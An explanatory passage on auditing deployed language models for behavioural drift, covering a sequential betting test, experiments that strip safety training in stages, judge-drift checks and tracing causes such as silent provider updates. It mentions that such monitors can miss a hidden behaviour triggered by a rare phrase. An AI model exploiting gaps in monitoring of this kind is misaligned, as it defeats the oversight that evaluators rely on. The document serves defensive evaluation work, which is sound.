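A model's average score can stay the same while its answers change, for example if it gives more excellent answers and more terrible ones. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares whole distributions of scores. The test needs a supply of prompts, a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1, and answers from both the old and the current model. If a hosted snapshot has changed, the evaluator can no longer query the old version and needs stored answers from it.

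The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1, and each new pair of answers multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(s) − φ(s′))/e^ε.

Here s is the old model's score, s′ is the current model's, and φ is a small neural network trained on earlier pairs to tell the two models apart. The tolerance ε is the largest change the evaluator is willing to ignore. With ε = 0 and identical models, the factor averages 1, so the bets make no profit on average. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/20, so the evaluator can check after every answer. If the models differ enough for wealth to grow by 3% per pair, it reaches 20 after about 100 pairs.

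Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in small stages and scored the toxicity of their answers. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered stage in almost 80% of trials with 2,000 samples, and its false-alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%. This sensitivity can't easily be converted into score points, because the distance between distributions depends on the network. The test can also miss narrow changes, such as a hidden behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers.

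In another trial, the test compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, on translation into Spanish and French. It detected a difference in nearly every run after 100 samples. Aya translated better, averaging 0.297 on a standard translation measure against Llama 3's 0.168. A detected shift can therefore be an improvement, and the evaluator has to look at the scores to tell whether it is. The time of day when the stored answers were collected also matters, because comparing night-time answers with daytime ones would make a daily cycle look like a shift.

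### Finding the cause

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) shows why the order of checks matters. It used gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot in the running example, to evaluate other AI systems. A measure called coupling averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper verified the protocol and the endpoint, then concluded that a silent model update was "the only plausible explanation".

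Sampling noise cannot explain such a difference. But a changed model would normally still produce some scatter, and a broken parser or empty replies would also produce eight exact zeros. Checking the stored responses would distinguish these explanations. Like any comparison of two dates, two batches also cannot distinguish a temporary fault in June from a permanent update.

The grader is a sensible place to start, because the evaluator controls it and can check it easily. Regrading old answers shows whether a judge model has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) turns this into a continuous test with a fixed set of answers labelled by people. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals, and a betting test like the one above tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. The answers never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap. On the same data, a simpler procedure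 tested in the paper raised alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

The evaluator next compares the logged prompts, settings, model name and tool versions from before and after the alarm, then reruns the old configuration if it still exists. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other parts of a deployed system that can drift, including the retrieval system, the tools and the policy on refusals. The model can also change while its name stays the same, because providers can point some names at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. For a product such as Claude Code, running the same tasks directly through the programming interface helps to separate changes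 in the model from changes in the software around it.

If the grader and the software are unchanged, the next step is to check the control series. If the control is steady, the main suspected cause is a change by the provider, and a jump in token probabilities on the same date would support that explanation.

Provider notices come last because they are often late or cover only some products. Anthropic published its account of the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code on April 23, fifty days after the first one began. An evaluator who found a decline in Claude Code in mid-March would have had no explanation from Anthropic for another month. The faults should not have lowered scores in tests run through the API.
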